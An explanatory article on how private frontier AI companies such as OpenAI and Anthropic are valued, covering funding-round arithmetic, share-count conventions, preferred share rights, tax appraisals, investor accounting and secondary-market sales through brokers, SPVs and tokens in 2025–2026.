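# How private frontier AI companies are valued, and what depends on the number

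## What is a private AI company's valuation, and who sets it?

A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, and it is quoted as the value of the whole company. For a company listed on a stock exchange, the figure is public and changes by the minute. Frontier AI companies, which train AI models that are among the most capable, grew very large before their shares traded on any exchange. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached a valuation of $852 billion in March 2026, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, reached $965 billion two months later. Each company negotiated its figure privately with a fairly small group of buyers.

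Several public decisions now rely on these valuations. Under charity law, a charity that gives up a claim on a company should get fair value for it, and OpenAI's charity exchanged such a claim for shares in October 2025. A wealth tax on founders requires a price for shares they have never sold. When an AI company or its owners promise to share future profits with the public, the value of that promise depends on the value of the company. Competition authorities may treat a high valuation as evidence that investors expect the company to keep prices up or rivals out.

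### Shares, private and listed

A share is one unit of ownership. Someone who holds one of every hundred shares owns 1% of the company, with a claim on 1% of whatever it pays out to its owners and 1% of the proceeds if another firm buys it. Most shares also carry a vote, but Amazon's shares in Anthropic do not, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). AllMind sells financial research tools, and its analysis uses filings and company statements but not press reports.

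Anthropic and OpenAI's operating business are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Shareholders still have a claim on profits, but they cannot insist that profit come first.

A listed company's shares trade on a stock exchange, where anyone with a brokerage account can buy them, and the company has to publish audited accounts. A private company largely chooses its own buyers, usually investment funds, other companies and very rich individuals, and it can keep its accounts to itself. In early September 2026, three months after investors had priced Anthropic at $965 billion, AllMind could find no published figure from the company for quarterly revenue, profit margin or net income. Anthropic had announced only a "run-rate", also known as annualised revenue, which is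 the sales of a short recent period scaled up to a year. The investors had seen more than the public, because private companies show prospective buyers figures under confidentiality. Journalists later learn some of these figures from people involved.

OpenAI is still private, but it has recently become more like a public company in who can invest in it. In its March funding round, it raised over $3 billion from individuals through banks. The fund manager ARK Invest also agreed to put OpenAI shares into several of its exchange-traded funds, which ordinary savers can buy.

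### How a funding round makes a price

In a funding round a company creates new shares and sells them, and the money goes to the company. Suppose a firm has 800 shares and an investor agrees to pay $10 each for 200 new ones. The 800 old shares, at the same $10, come to $8,000: that is the pre-money valuation. Adding the $2,000 of new cash gives a post-money valuation of $10,000, and the investor owns 200 shares out of 1,000. In general:

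post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money

stake sold = new money ÷ post-money valuation

In practice, the two sides usually negotiate the valuation, then divide the pre-money figure by the existing number of shares to get the price per share. Both the definition of an existing share and the special rights that investors' shares often carry are more complicated than they look.

OpenAI's funding round in early 2026 worked this way. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published on 27 February, reported $110 billion of new investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. Amazon put in $50 billion, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank put in $30 billion each. More investors joined over the next month, and on 31 March OpenAI (2026) closed the round with $122 billion of "committed capital", meaning money that investors have promised but may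 not yet have paid. Adding that $122 billion to the $730 billion gives the $852 billion valuation that newspapers reported.

Three buyers thus supplied nine-tenths of the money, and everyone who invested later paid the price those three had accepted in February. The whole round bought about 14% of the company, but the new price also applied to the 86% that nobody sold. OpenAI said in February that the round had raised the value of its charity's stake to over $180 billion, a gain that did not require the charity to sell any shares.

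The difference between a pre-money valuation of $730 billion and a post-money valuation of $852 billion is the cash that investors put in. The share price did not change, but a reader who confuses the two kinds of valuation could mistake the difference for a 17% gain in a month. The proper comparison between two rounds is the earlier round's post-money valuation against the later round's pre-money valuation, because only that shows how the price of an existing share changed.

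### Who decides

The company proposes a price, and one or more lead investors, who put in large sums and negotiate the terms, accept it or push back. Smaller investors mostly either accept the price or don't invest. Outsiders seldom see the negotiations, but details of OpenAI's latest round leaked at nearly every stage.

In September 2026 OpenAI sought to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reports that two investors put the opening figure at $1.5 trillion. Some investors balked. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reports that by late October the company had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, with investors from the United Arab Emirates and the American fund Coatue in the lead, and wanted signatures within about a week. At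 the deadline some investors cut their planned investments, and OpenAI lowered its goal to $20 billion at most. On 6 November it closed on the first $11 billion, with SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX among the buyers.

That $11 billion bought less than 1% of the company. It was the basis on which OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the round valued the company at almost one and a half times its March valuation, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026). The arithmetic is correct, but the increase of nearly $400 billion rests on a purchase about a thirty-sixth of that size.

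On stock exchanges, too, trades in a small fraction of a company's shares set the price of the whole company. But shareholders there who think the price is too high can sell, and others can bet on a fall. In a private round, investors who think the price is too high mostly just stay away, so the valuation reflects only what the buyers agreed to pay. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an adviser to wealthy investors told the *Financial Times* that not one client wanted to invest in OpenAI's round. Enough refusals can still lower the price, as they did in October, when they took $150 billion off OpenAI's asking price.

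Reports even disagree on whether the $1.25 trillion is a pre-money or post-money figure. Dina, following the broadcaster CNBC, gives it as pre-money. The investment news site HedgeCo.Net, in *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026), follows the *Financial Times* and gives it as post-money. The two differ by the amount raised, which is under 2% of the valuation for a $20 billion round but would have been $122 billion in March.

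### The valuations since March 2025

The table below lists the two companies' funding rounds by date. The Anthropic rows come from Anthropic's announcements, which AllMind collected, and the OpenAI rows up to March 2026 come from OpenAI's. The last two columns are ratios. The multiple is the valuation divided by the annualised revenue that the company stated or the press reported around that time.

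| Date | Company | New money | Post-money valuation | Stake sold | Multiple of annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 5.7% | not stated |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | $300 billion | 13.3% | not stated |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% | under 36.6 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% | 27.1 |
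| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion | 14.3% | 35.5 |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion | 6.7% | 20.5 |
| November 2026 (still open) | OpenAI | $11 billion so far | $1.25 trillion (pre- or post-money disputed) | 0.9% so far | 25.0 |

Anthropic was worth about a fifth as much as OpenAI in March 2025 and had overtaken it by May 2026. Revenue growth helped drive this rise. Between September 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic's valuation rose about fivefold while its annualised revenue rose about ninefold, from just over $5 billion to $47 billion, so investors in May paid much less per dollar of revenue than investors in September.

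A revenue multiple is only as reliable as the revenue figure, and the company decides which weeks to annualise and what to count as a sale. Landymore recounts that in September OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had indicated a month before. An asking price of $1.4 trillion was 20 times revenue at the earlier figure of roughly $70 billion, close to the multiple Anthropic's buyers had paid in May, but 28 times at $50 billion. The revision is probably only part of why investors held out for a lower price, since AI companies' share prices were also falling that autumn. It is hard to imagine a listed company's shareholders learning so late, and so informally, that sales were more than a quarter below what they had heard.

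### Who is private and who is listed

A private company becomes a listed one through an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public on a stock exchange. In the United States, it begins by sending the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a draft of Form S-1, which sets out its accounts and risks. The draft can stay confidential at first, but the company must publish it at least 15 days before the road show, a series of meetings where the company and its banks pitch the shares to investors. The company and its banks set the offer price once they know how many shares investors want and at what price, and then trading starts.

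Companies list on an exchange to reach the widest possible range of investors. Listing also makes it easier for early backers and employees to turn their shares into cash, as Fiegerman (2026) notes in *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*. Anthropic submitted its draft IPO filing on 1 June 2026, days after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026) quotes the company as saying that this gave it the "option to go public". It listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, raising $81 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

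xAI, the maker of the Grok models, belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which listed on 12 June 2026. Buyers of SpaceX shares get rockets, satellites and AI in one bundle, so the market puts no separate price on xAI. The same is true of Google DeepMind and of Meta's AI laboratories, whose parent companies have been on the stock market for many years.

OpenAI is still private, and its expected listing date keeps changing. It too submitted a confidential draft in June, warning that "it may be a while" because some of its plans were easier to carry out as a private company. In August Friar told staff that OpenAI would be public in 2027. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "an ill-advised moment" to list. In early November its president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready in 2027, and by 2 December the expected date was the first half of that year,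 according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*.

OpenAI cannot wait indefinitely, because it made an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. Kitson notes that it has no official credit rating, which makes cheap loans hard to get, so its main way to pay its bills is to sell shares, privately or on an exchange. The autumn round is meant to fund it until the listing. SoftBank and the venture capital firm Sequoia are expected to contribute, but the round was still open at the start of December, and some analysts thought OpenAI might have to accept a valuation below $1.25 trillion to finish it.

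## Why is the headline figure not the value of the company?

Multiplying a share price by the number of shares gives a company's value only if everyone agrees on that number and every share is worth as much as the one just sold. Both conditions are doubtful for a private AI company.

Anthropic's listing illustrates the counting problem. On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, the company published a price range of $70 to $78 a share. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that by midday, press reports valued the company at anywhere from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion. *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story, gave a figure of up to $1.02 trillion. *Anthropic seeks valuation of about $1.3 trillion* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, was based on the same filing.

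### Two ways to count shares

The lower figures use the basic count, which covers only shares that exist. According to Singh (2026), in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, Anthropic expected to have about 13.09 billion shares outstanding once it had sold the new ones:

13.09 billion × $70 = $916 billion

13.09 billion × $78 = $1.02 trillion

The higher figures use the fully diluted count, which adds shares that Anthropic has promised or may have to issue. These include options, which let employees buy shares at a fixed price; restricted stock units, which turn into shares if the employee stays long enough; and convertible securities, such as loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives fully diluted valuations of $1.26 trillion at $70 a share and about $1.4 trillion at $78. Dividing either valuation by its share price gives about 18 billion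 shares, which puts the added shares at about 4.9 billion.

| Share price | Basic (13.09 billion shares) | Fully diluted (about 18 billion shares) |
|---|---|---|
| $70 (bottom of the range) | $0.92 trillion | $1.26 trillion |
| $74 (midpoint) | $0.97 trillion | $1.33 trillion |
| $78 (top of the range) | $1.02 trillion | $1.40 trillion |

The $1.5 trillion valuation at which Anthropic listed is also fully diluted. Using the basic share count, it was about $1.1 trillion, even including the 302 million new shares Anthropic sold beyond the number in its November filing (Anthropic, 2026).

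A holding is worth the same under either share count. At $78 a share, an investor's 130.9 million shares are worth $10.2 billion. The count does affect the investor's percentage of the company, which is 1% today but would be 0.73% if every promised share were issued.

Stock exchanges and financial data services normally use the basic share count for listed companies, so it is the better one for comparing Anthropic with Microsoft or Nvidia. Private funding rounds customarily use the fully diluted count, which makes it better for comparing November's price with May's. Mixing the two can be badly misleading. At the bottom of the range, the basic valuation of $916 billion looks like a 5% fall from May's fully diluted $965 billion. The fully diluted valuation was $1.26 trillion, and subtracting about $82 billion of new money gives a pre-money valuation of $1.18 trillion, a rise of 22%. At the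 top of the range, the rise is 36%. The price of a single share presumably rose somewhat less, since Anthropic kept promising shares to employees in the meantime.

Revenue multiples also depend on which share count is used. Parekh puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $81 billion at the end of October, so the top of the range is about 17 times revenue on the fully diluted count but under 13 times on the basic count.

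The fully diluted count comes closer to what the whole company is worth to everyone with a claim on it, because employees' options and stock units are real claims. It still overstates those claims a little, partly because employees must pay the company to use their options. This correction can be small. *SEC Form 4* (Rao, 2026), a disclosure that US law requires when a listed company's executives trade its shares, shows that Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, used options to buy 830,000 shares at $1.299 each and sold them for $90 to $92 each. He paid Anthropic about $1.1 million, enough for the company to buy back about 12,000 shares at $90, so the options in effect added about 818,000 shares. An option to buy one share at $80 would have added only a ninth of a share. Stock units are harder to adjust for, because some employees will leave before theirs turn into shares, and the rest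 will earn them partly through future work.

Even the basic share count includes some special classes of share that, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), carry votes but no economic rights.

Whichever share count is used, the valuation also includes the company's cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing. At the midpoint of the price range, the sale would have added about $85 billion. The fully diluted valuation of $1.33 trillion therefore included about $216 billion in cash, leaving about $1.1 trillion for the business itself.

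### What preferred shares are worth

One price seldom fits every share in a private company, because investors in funding rounds usually buy preferred shares, which carry rights that the ordinary shares of founders and employees lack. Anthropic's two main share classes, A and N, differ only in voting and conversion, so one price has fitted both since the listing.

The most common of these rights is liquidation preference, the right to be repaid first. The firm in the previous section has 800 ordinary shares and sells an investor 200 new ones at $10 each, for a post-money valuation of $10,000. If the new shares are preferred and another company buys the firm, the investor can either take back its $2,000 before anyone else gets paid, or swap its shares for ordinary ones and take a fifth of the proceeds.

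Ignoring interest, suppose the company has only two futures, each equally likely. In one, a buyer pays $15,000. The investor swaps its shares and receives $3,000, and each ordinary share receives $15. In the other, a buyer pays only $1,000. The investor takes all of it, and the ordinary shares receive nothing.

On average the investor gets $2,000, exactly what it paid, so $10 was a fair price for a preferred share. An ordinary share returns $7.50 on average. The 800 ordinary shares are worth $6,000 and the 200 preferred shares $2,000, so the whole company is worth $8,000, which is also the average of the two sale prices. The $10,000 headline figure is 25% too high because it applies the price of a preferred share, which is protected against a bad sale, to 800 ordinary shares that lack that protection.

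Preferred shares normally turn into ordinary shares when the company lists, and lose their right to be repaid first. Some investors therefore negotiate an IPO price guarantee, which gives them extra shares if the company lists below an agreed price. If the company lists at a total value of $5,000, then without a guarantee each share is worth $5 and the investor has lost half its money. If the investor is guaranteed its $2,000, it receives extra shares until it owns two-fifths of the company, and each share is worth only $3.75. Other investors can veto any listing below the price they paid, and can ask for something in return for giving up the veto.

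Protection against dilution covers a different danger, which is that the company later sells shares more cheaply. The usual version lowers the price at which preferred shares convert into ordinary ones:

new conversion price = old conversion price × (existing shares + shares the new money would have bought at the old price) ÷ (existing shares + shares actually issued)

If the firm later sells 250 shares at $5, it raises $1,250, enough to buy 125 shares at $10. The conversion price falls to $10 × (1,000 + 125) ÷ (1,000 + 250) = $9. The investor's $2,000 of preferred shares then converts into 222 ordinary shares instead of 200, which dilutes everyone without the protection.

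### How large the overstatement is

The best-known attempt to measure the effect is *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2020). It covers 135 US unicorns, private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, and uses legal filings to identify the rights of each class of share.

Their method extends the two-futures example to a range of futures. For each company, the researchers work out what every class of share would receive at any final value. An ordinary share in a company with preferred investors resembles an option, since it pays nothing until those investors have their money back and rises with the company's value after that, so the researchers use the mathematics of option pricing. They assume that the company's total value moves up and down at random until a sale, a listing or a failure, and they average what each class receives over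 the possible paths. They then work backwards to the company's fair value, which is the total at which the model's price for the newest preferred share matches what investors paid for it.

The reported valuations were on average 48% above fair value, so a typical company with a headline figure of $1.48 billion was worth about $1 billion. For 14 of the 135 companies, the headline figure was more than double the fair value. In the working-paper version, Gornall and Strebulaev found that 65 of the companies lost their unicorn status because their fair value was below $1 billion. Ordinary shares were 58% overvalued, so one with a headline price of $10 was worth about $6.30.

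The generous terms behind these results were fairly common. In the same sample, 14% of the companies had guaranteed recent investors a return at IPO, 24% had let them veto a listing at a lower price, and 32% had given them the right to be repaid before all other investors.

These fair values come from a model, not from actual purchases of the companies at those prices. They depend on assumptions about how much a company's value fluctuates and how often it ends up being sold rather than listed. The right to be repaid first matters most when a company is sold at a low price.

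The 48% figure probably fits Anthropic badly, since its investors seem to have had fairly plain terms. Forge, a marketplace for private shares, lists the May 2026 round with a right to get back the amount invested, while some companies promise a multiple of it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the charter in force before the listing. Holders of voting preferred shares chose one of the seven directors. Protection against dilution applied if Anthropic issued certain kinds of shares without that director's approval, for example under a new employee option plan.

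A rough calculation shows how much the right to be repaid first might have added to May's price. Investors put in $65 billion for 6.7% of the company. If another firm had then bought Anthropic for $500 billion, a 6.7% share would have been worth $34 billion, but the right to be repaid first would have returned the full $65 billion, which is $31 billion more. If there was a 10% chance of such a sale, the right was worth about $3 billion, or 5% of what the investors paid, and the headline figure was about 5% too high. The chance was probably lower than 10%, because few firms could afford Anthropic, and it filed for its listing four days after announcing the round. The right hardly mattered to older investors. Anyone who bought at the $61.5 billion valuation of March 2025 would have preferred their money back to their shares only if the price had fallen by around nine-tenths.

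The estimate depends almost entirely on the chance of a cheap sale. Anthropic had about $900 billion in computing and infrastructure commitments, which could conceivably lead to such a sale if its revenue collapsed. An investor who saw that risk would value the right more highly, and so value the ordinary shares less. OpenAI's prospectus is still confidential, so it is harder to judge how simple its investors' terms are.

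### The tax appraisal

A private company also needs an official price for its ordinary shares, because it pays its staff partly in options. Under section 409A of the US tax code, an option's exercise price, which is what the employee pays for each share, should be no lower than the share's fair market value on the day the company grants the option. Fair market value is the price an informed buyer and seller would agree on if neither had to trade. If the exercise price is too low, the employee can owe income tax as the option vests, before selling anything, plus an additional 20% tax and interest.

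To avoid this, companies hire an outside appraiser. The tax authority generally accepts the appraisal for up to 12 months, unless it is grossly unreasonable or something important happens to the company in the meantime.

Appraisers often use much the same method as Gornall and Strebulaev. They start from the price of the latest preferred share, solve for the value of the whole company, and divide that value among the classes of share. They then usually apply a discount because ordinary shares in a private company are hard to sell. In the small example, a 20% discount reduces the value of an ordinary share from $7.50 to $6. The firm could announce a valuation based on $10 a share and grant options at $6 in the same week without breaking any rule.

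Companies gain from a low appraisal because it lets them set a low exercise price on options, and employees keep whatever the share is worth above that price. Appraisals therefore probably tend to be too low, while headline valuations tend to be too high. As a company nears a listing, SEC staff often ask why it recently granted options with exercise prices far below the expected offer price, which tends to push appraisals up.

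Rao's option probably reflects one of these old appraisals. It expires in May 2034, and options commonly last ten years, so Anthropic most likely granted it in May 2024. If so, $1.299 is roughly what an appraiser then thought an ordinary share was worth, adjusted for any later share splits. The shares sold for about seventy times as much in November 2026. Almost all of that gap must come from the company's growth, because no plausible discount for ordinary shares is nearly that large.

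### The price in investors' accounts

Investors also have to value their holdings, because funds and listed companies report what they own. For assets reported at fair value, US accounting rules sort the estimates into three levels by the evidence behind them. Level 1 uses the quoted price of the identical asset on an active market, as for a listed share. Level 2 uses other market evidence, such as the price of a similar asset. Level 3 relies on inputs that aren't observable in a market, so the holder uses a model and its own assumptions. Shares in private companies usually fall under Level 3.

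A fund usually starts from the price of the last funding round and adjusts it as the company's sales change, or as the share prices of similar listed companies rise and fall. Managers make these adjustments differently, so two funds can report different values for the same share on the same day.

Level 3 figures and tax appraisals are not very independent checks on the headline valuation, because both usually start from the price that investors paid in the latest round. If that price was too high, both will probably be too high as well, though the appraiser's discounts may hide the error.

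These estimates can greatly affect reported profits because an investor can report a gain without selling any shares. About half of Amazon's and Google's recent AI profit gains came from marking up their stakes in Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which cites *Fortune*.

The rise in Anthropic's share price had the opposite effect on its own accounts. Anthropic had raised money through convertible loans, which become more valuable to the lenders when the shares go up, and the company has to record that increase as a loss. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's loss of about $80 billion in the first half of 2026 to this revaluation. Its cash flow over the same six months was positive, at $3.9 billion.

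Since 19 November, holders of Anthropic's listed shares have been able to value them at their stock exchange price. OpenAI's investors still have to estimate the value of theirs.

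## What do sales of existing shares show?

Between funding rounds, a price can also come from a secondary sale, in which employees or earlier investors sell shares they already own. The money goes to the sellers, not the company. Sellers often know the company well, and some need cash, so their choices can reveal things that a funding round does not.

### How a sale works

An employee can sell shares only after stock units have turned into shares or after using options to buy some. The seller also needs the company's permission. OpenAI (2025) requires its written consent for any direct or indirect transfer of its shares, and treats transfers without it as void. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) notes that most start-ups require board approval for sales of ordinary shares, and that limits on preferred shares become much more common once a valuation passes $10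 billion.

Many companies also have a right of first refusal, which lets them buy the shares themselves on the terms an outsider has offered. If an employee agrees to sell 20 shares to a fund at $9 each, the company can buy them itself for $180, and the fund gets none. The decision can take 90 days or more. Companies have used this right at an average rate of 17.7% since 2019, according to figures from Forge reported in *Q2 2026 US VC Secondary Market Watch* (Zheng and Wilkins, 2026), a study by the data company PitchBook. A company gains most by matching a low price, so outsiders probably end up with fewer of the bargains.

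In a one-off sale the buyer and seller negotiate the price, often through a broker. In a tender offer the company usually agrees on one price with the buyers in advance, and decides who may sell and how much. Employees can then only sell at that price or keep their shares.

Some buyers learn much more about the company than others. A large fund that already owns shares may see the accounts under a confidentiality agreement. Many other buyers have no information rights, meaning no contractual claim to see the accounts, and may be buying from an employee who knows far more than they do.

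### Two OpenAI sales

In August 2025, OpenAI's staff were planning to sell about $6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation, according to *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025). The buyers included SoftBank and the American funds Thrive Capital and Dragoneer, all existing investors in OpenAI. *OpenAI reportedly closes new $6.6B secondary sale at $500B valuation* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) reports that OpenAI later raised the limit to $10.3 billion and let current and former staff sell if they had held their shares for at least two years. By early October, they had sold about $6.6 billion.

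The price valued OpenAI at two-thirds more than the $300 billion valuation in its funding round that March. Outside investors who could have put their money elsewhere paid this price, which is evidence of demand, though only for about 1.3% of the company. These investors already held OpenAI shares, and a higher price also raised the reported value of those shares, so their purchases are weaker evidence than purchases by new investors would be.

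SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI staff saw employees' confidence in the fact that $3.7 billion of the $10.3 billion limit on share sales went unused. If buyers would have taken the full amount, the staff were right that shares were scarce at that price, and it would have taken a higher price to attract more sellers. But OpenAI set the limit, and buyers may not have wanted that much. The original plan was for only $6 billion. Some employees may also have held back for tax reasons, or because they had already sold shares in 2024.

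In August 2026 current and former OpenAI staff sold about $7 billion of shares at a valuation of $852 billion, the same as in the company's March funding round. Two people familiar with the deal told Bloomberg that OpenAI had bought the shares itself, with no outside investors, according to 赵's article *OpenAI斥资70亿美元回购员工股份，估值8520亿美元静待上市窗口* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. CNBC confirmed the sale and found that OpenAI had been planning it since the March round, according to 李's *IPO前再套现* on the same site.

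A buyback like this is weak evidence of outside demand. Smalera (2026), who writes for the share-trading platform Augment, notes that OpenAI set the terms and made the only bid. Augment earns money from trades between outsiders, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the point is sound. OpenAI also had a reason not to buy at a valuation below $852 billion, since a lower price would have suggested that its value had fallen as it prepared to list.

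Overpaying would also have cost the remaining shareholders very little. Suppose OpenAI was worth only $426 billion, half of its $852 billion valuation. Spending $7 billion on shares at the $852 billion valuation would have left $419 billion of value spread over 99.2% of the original shares, so each remaining share would have lost about 0.8% of its value. A purchase this small therefore gives a company very little reason to get the price right.

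The sale does show that many employees were willing to sell at that price. Brokers were quoting OpenAI at about $933 billion in July, so staff accepted roughly 9% less, probably because few of them could sell any other way. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the head of the data firm Caplight as saying that many OpenAI staff had fully owned their shares for some time, which puts pressure on a company to let them sell.

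Anthropic's employees were less eager to sell. The same report cites *The Information*, a technology news site, on a tender offer in early 2026. Investors were reportedly ready to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of shares, but employees sold less than that. Some may have expected a better price after a listing. Anthropic's valuation more than doubled by May, so those who kept their shares made large gains on paper.

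### Brokers, pooled vehicles, forwards and tokens

Outside tender offers, buyers and sellers find each other through brokers and marketplaces such as Forge and Hiive. Nobody knows the total value of these sales. Zheng and Wilkins estimate that investors sold $107.1 billion of US start-up shares directly in the year to June 2026, but they could trace only $29.7 billion of it. They estimated the rest by assuming how likely investors were to sell, depending on how long ago they had bought. Most of the trading is in a few companies, and the five most traded made up half of Hiive's volume in the spring of 2026.

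In the simplest trade, the seller transfers shares directly to the buyer, and the company adds the buyer's name to its register of shareholders. Companies that want few shareholders often refuse to allow this, so buyers have found other ways to invest.

A special purpose vehicle (SPV) is a company or partnership that exists to hold one investment. Its members pool their money, and the AI company's register lists the SPV as a single shareholder. The AI company has to approve only that first SPV. Another SPV can then buy a stake in the first one and sell stakes in itself to people the AI company may never hear about. On Caplight, trades through single-layer SPVs overtook direct trades by value in the first half of 2026.

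In a forward contract, a shareholder takes money now and promises to hand over shares later, typically once the company has listed and the restrictions have ended. Until then the buyer has only that promise, and loses out if the seller goes bankrupt or breaks it.

Tokens are units on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, and anyone with the right software can trade them. PreStocks, which sells tokens tied to private companies, says each token is backed by a share held through an SPV. PreStocks had not published the promised proof of this backing by May 2026, according to CoinMarketCap's *Anthropic and OpenAI Warn Pre-IPO Token Structures Are Invalid*.

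Each layer can charge fees, which often include 15% to 20% of the profit. Suppose an investor puts $100 into an SPV that holds its shares through another SPV, and each takes 5% upfront and 20% of any profit. Only $90.25 goes into the shares. If the shares double to $180.50, the inner SPV takes $17.10 and the outer one takes $12.68. The investor is left with about $151, a gain of $51 instead of the $100 they would have made by owning the shares directly without fees.

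Fees can make the same share look more or less expensive. In this example, the investor pays $100 for $90.25 worth of shares, so if the shares changed hands at a $965 billion valuation, the investor paid the equivalent of a valuation of about $1.07 trillion. Fees on profit reduce what a careful buyer will bid. A buyer who expects a share to be worth $150 and wants a 25% return can pay $120 without fees, but only about $114 if a fifth of the profit goes to fees.

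### Anthropic's warning

On 12 May 2026 Anthropic updated a notice about sales of its stock, first published in February. Anthropic (2026) wrote that any transfer without its board's approval "is void and will not be recognized on our books and records". It also said it did not allow SPVs to acquire its shares, and that forward contracts and tokens might have no value.

The notice also named eight firms that were not authorised to trade Anthropic's shares, including Forge and Hiive. Both told Axios that they handled only transfers Anthropic had approved. Investors still panicked. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Stock Crackdown Jolts Buyers in Pre-IPO AI Startups* (2026) quotes one member asking "Are we screwed?" in a chat group for the investment offices of rich families.

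Token prices fell within hours. The Block's *Anthropic, OpenAI tokenized PreStocks on Solana plunge after unauthorized equity transfer warnings* (2026) reports that PreStocks' Anthropic token had lost 38% and its OpenAI token 46% by the next morning. OpenAI's notice about transfers dates from July 2025, so many holders had probably not read it or not expected anyone to act on it. The markets were tiny, with about $8.3 million of Anthropic tokens and $2.2 million of OpenAI tokens outstanding after the fall.

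The Anthropic token had peaked at $1,409.99 on 11 May, the day before the warning. About two months later it was trading at roughly $640 to $740, according to CoinGecko's *Anthropic PreStocks*. In the meantime Anthropic had raised money at a $965 billion valuation, and brokers' quotes for its shares had gone up. Since the company's value was rising, the token's fall of about half must mostly reflect doubt about whether it gave its holder any claim on the company.

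Anthropic had cut its list to four firms by the end of May and to one, Unicorns Exchange, by mid-July. Hiive's chief executive complained that Anthropic had never contacted the firm before naming it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic named eight firms selling its shares illegally*. According to Anthropic's notice, removing a firm from the list does not mean that Anthropic recognises the firm's investments.

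Anthropic seemed unlikely to cancel many existing holdings. Axios expected little enforcement, because a legal fight could have delayed the listing. Under the law of Delaware, where many US companies are registered, a restriction that a company adds after someone buys shares generally binds that person only if they agree to it. A company also can't easily detect a private contract between one of its approved shareholders and an outsider. Zheng and Wilkins likewise thought the stricter stance would mainly affect new SPVs.

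### Prices above and below the last round

In 2026, brokers' prices for OpenAI and Anthropic shares moved far from the companies' funding-round prices, and not always in the same direction. The early April figures below come from Parmar's *OpenAI Is Falling Out of Favor With Secondary Buyers* (2026), the late April figures from The Next Web's *Anthropic reportedly hits $1 trillion implied valuation on secondary markets* (2026), and the July figures from Business Insider's *OpenAI has seen a 'resurgence' of interest in secondary markets*.

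| Date in 2026 | Company | Last funding round | Brokers' price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early April | OpenAI | $852 billion | about $765 billion | −10% |
| Early April | Anthropic | $380 billion | about $600 billion | +58% |
| Late April | OpenAI | $852 billion | about $880 billion | +3% |
| Late April | Anthropic | $380 billion | about $1 trillion | +163% |
| July | OpenAI | $852 billion | $933 billion | +10% |
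| July | Anthropic | $965 billion | $1.2 trillion | +24% |

The early April price for OpenAI came only a day after the company finished raising $122 billion at the higher valuation. About half a dozen funds were trying to sell $600 million of its shares through the broker Next Round Capital, whose founder said he could not find a buyer among hundreds of institutions. Those shares made up 0.07% of the company, and shareholders in a listed company of similar size could normally sell that much within a day.

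Parmar explains how a round can succeed while existing shares go unsold. Companies often invite their investors to buy more in a new round, and an investor who fears offending the founders may accept and then quietly sell some shares. Some of the money in a round therefore comes from investors who would rather own less. OpenAI was also competing with these sellers, because banks were offering its shares to wealthy clients without the usual fee on profits. Those clients had little reason to pay a broker the same price.

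Anthropic's shares, by contrast, had far more buyers than sellers. When almost nobody will sell, the few most eager buyers set the price. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic surpasses biggest rival OpenAI in secondary market valuation* mentions an investor who offered a 14-acre estate for shares. People who thought the price was far too high could do little to lower it unless they already owned shares.

Many of the figures are also offers, not completed sales. The $1.15 trillion valuation of Anthropic that The Next Web reported in April was based on a price at which one shareholder was willing to sell, and the $1.05 trillion it reported was based on a bid that another shareholder described. Two brokers can easily give different prices for the same company in the same week, because there is no public record of trades to check them against.

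Still, scarcity and excitement explain only part of Anthropic's premium, because the $380 billion valuation it was measured against was out of date. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion by March. Brokers' prices can change within days of such news, while a funding-round price stays the same until the next round.

The price from an old funding round can be too high as well as too low. Forge's data, which Zheng and Wilkins reproduce, cover a much wider group of start-ups. Shares in companies that last raised money in 2021, when start-up valuations were very high, typically traded 59% below that round's price. The discount was 20% for companies that last raised money in 2024 and zero for those that last raised it in 2026.

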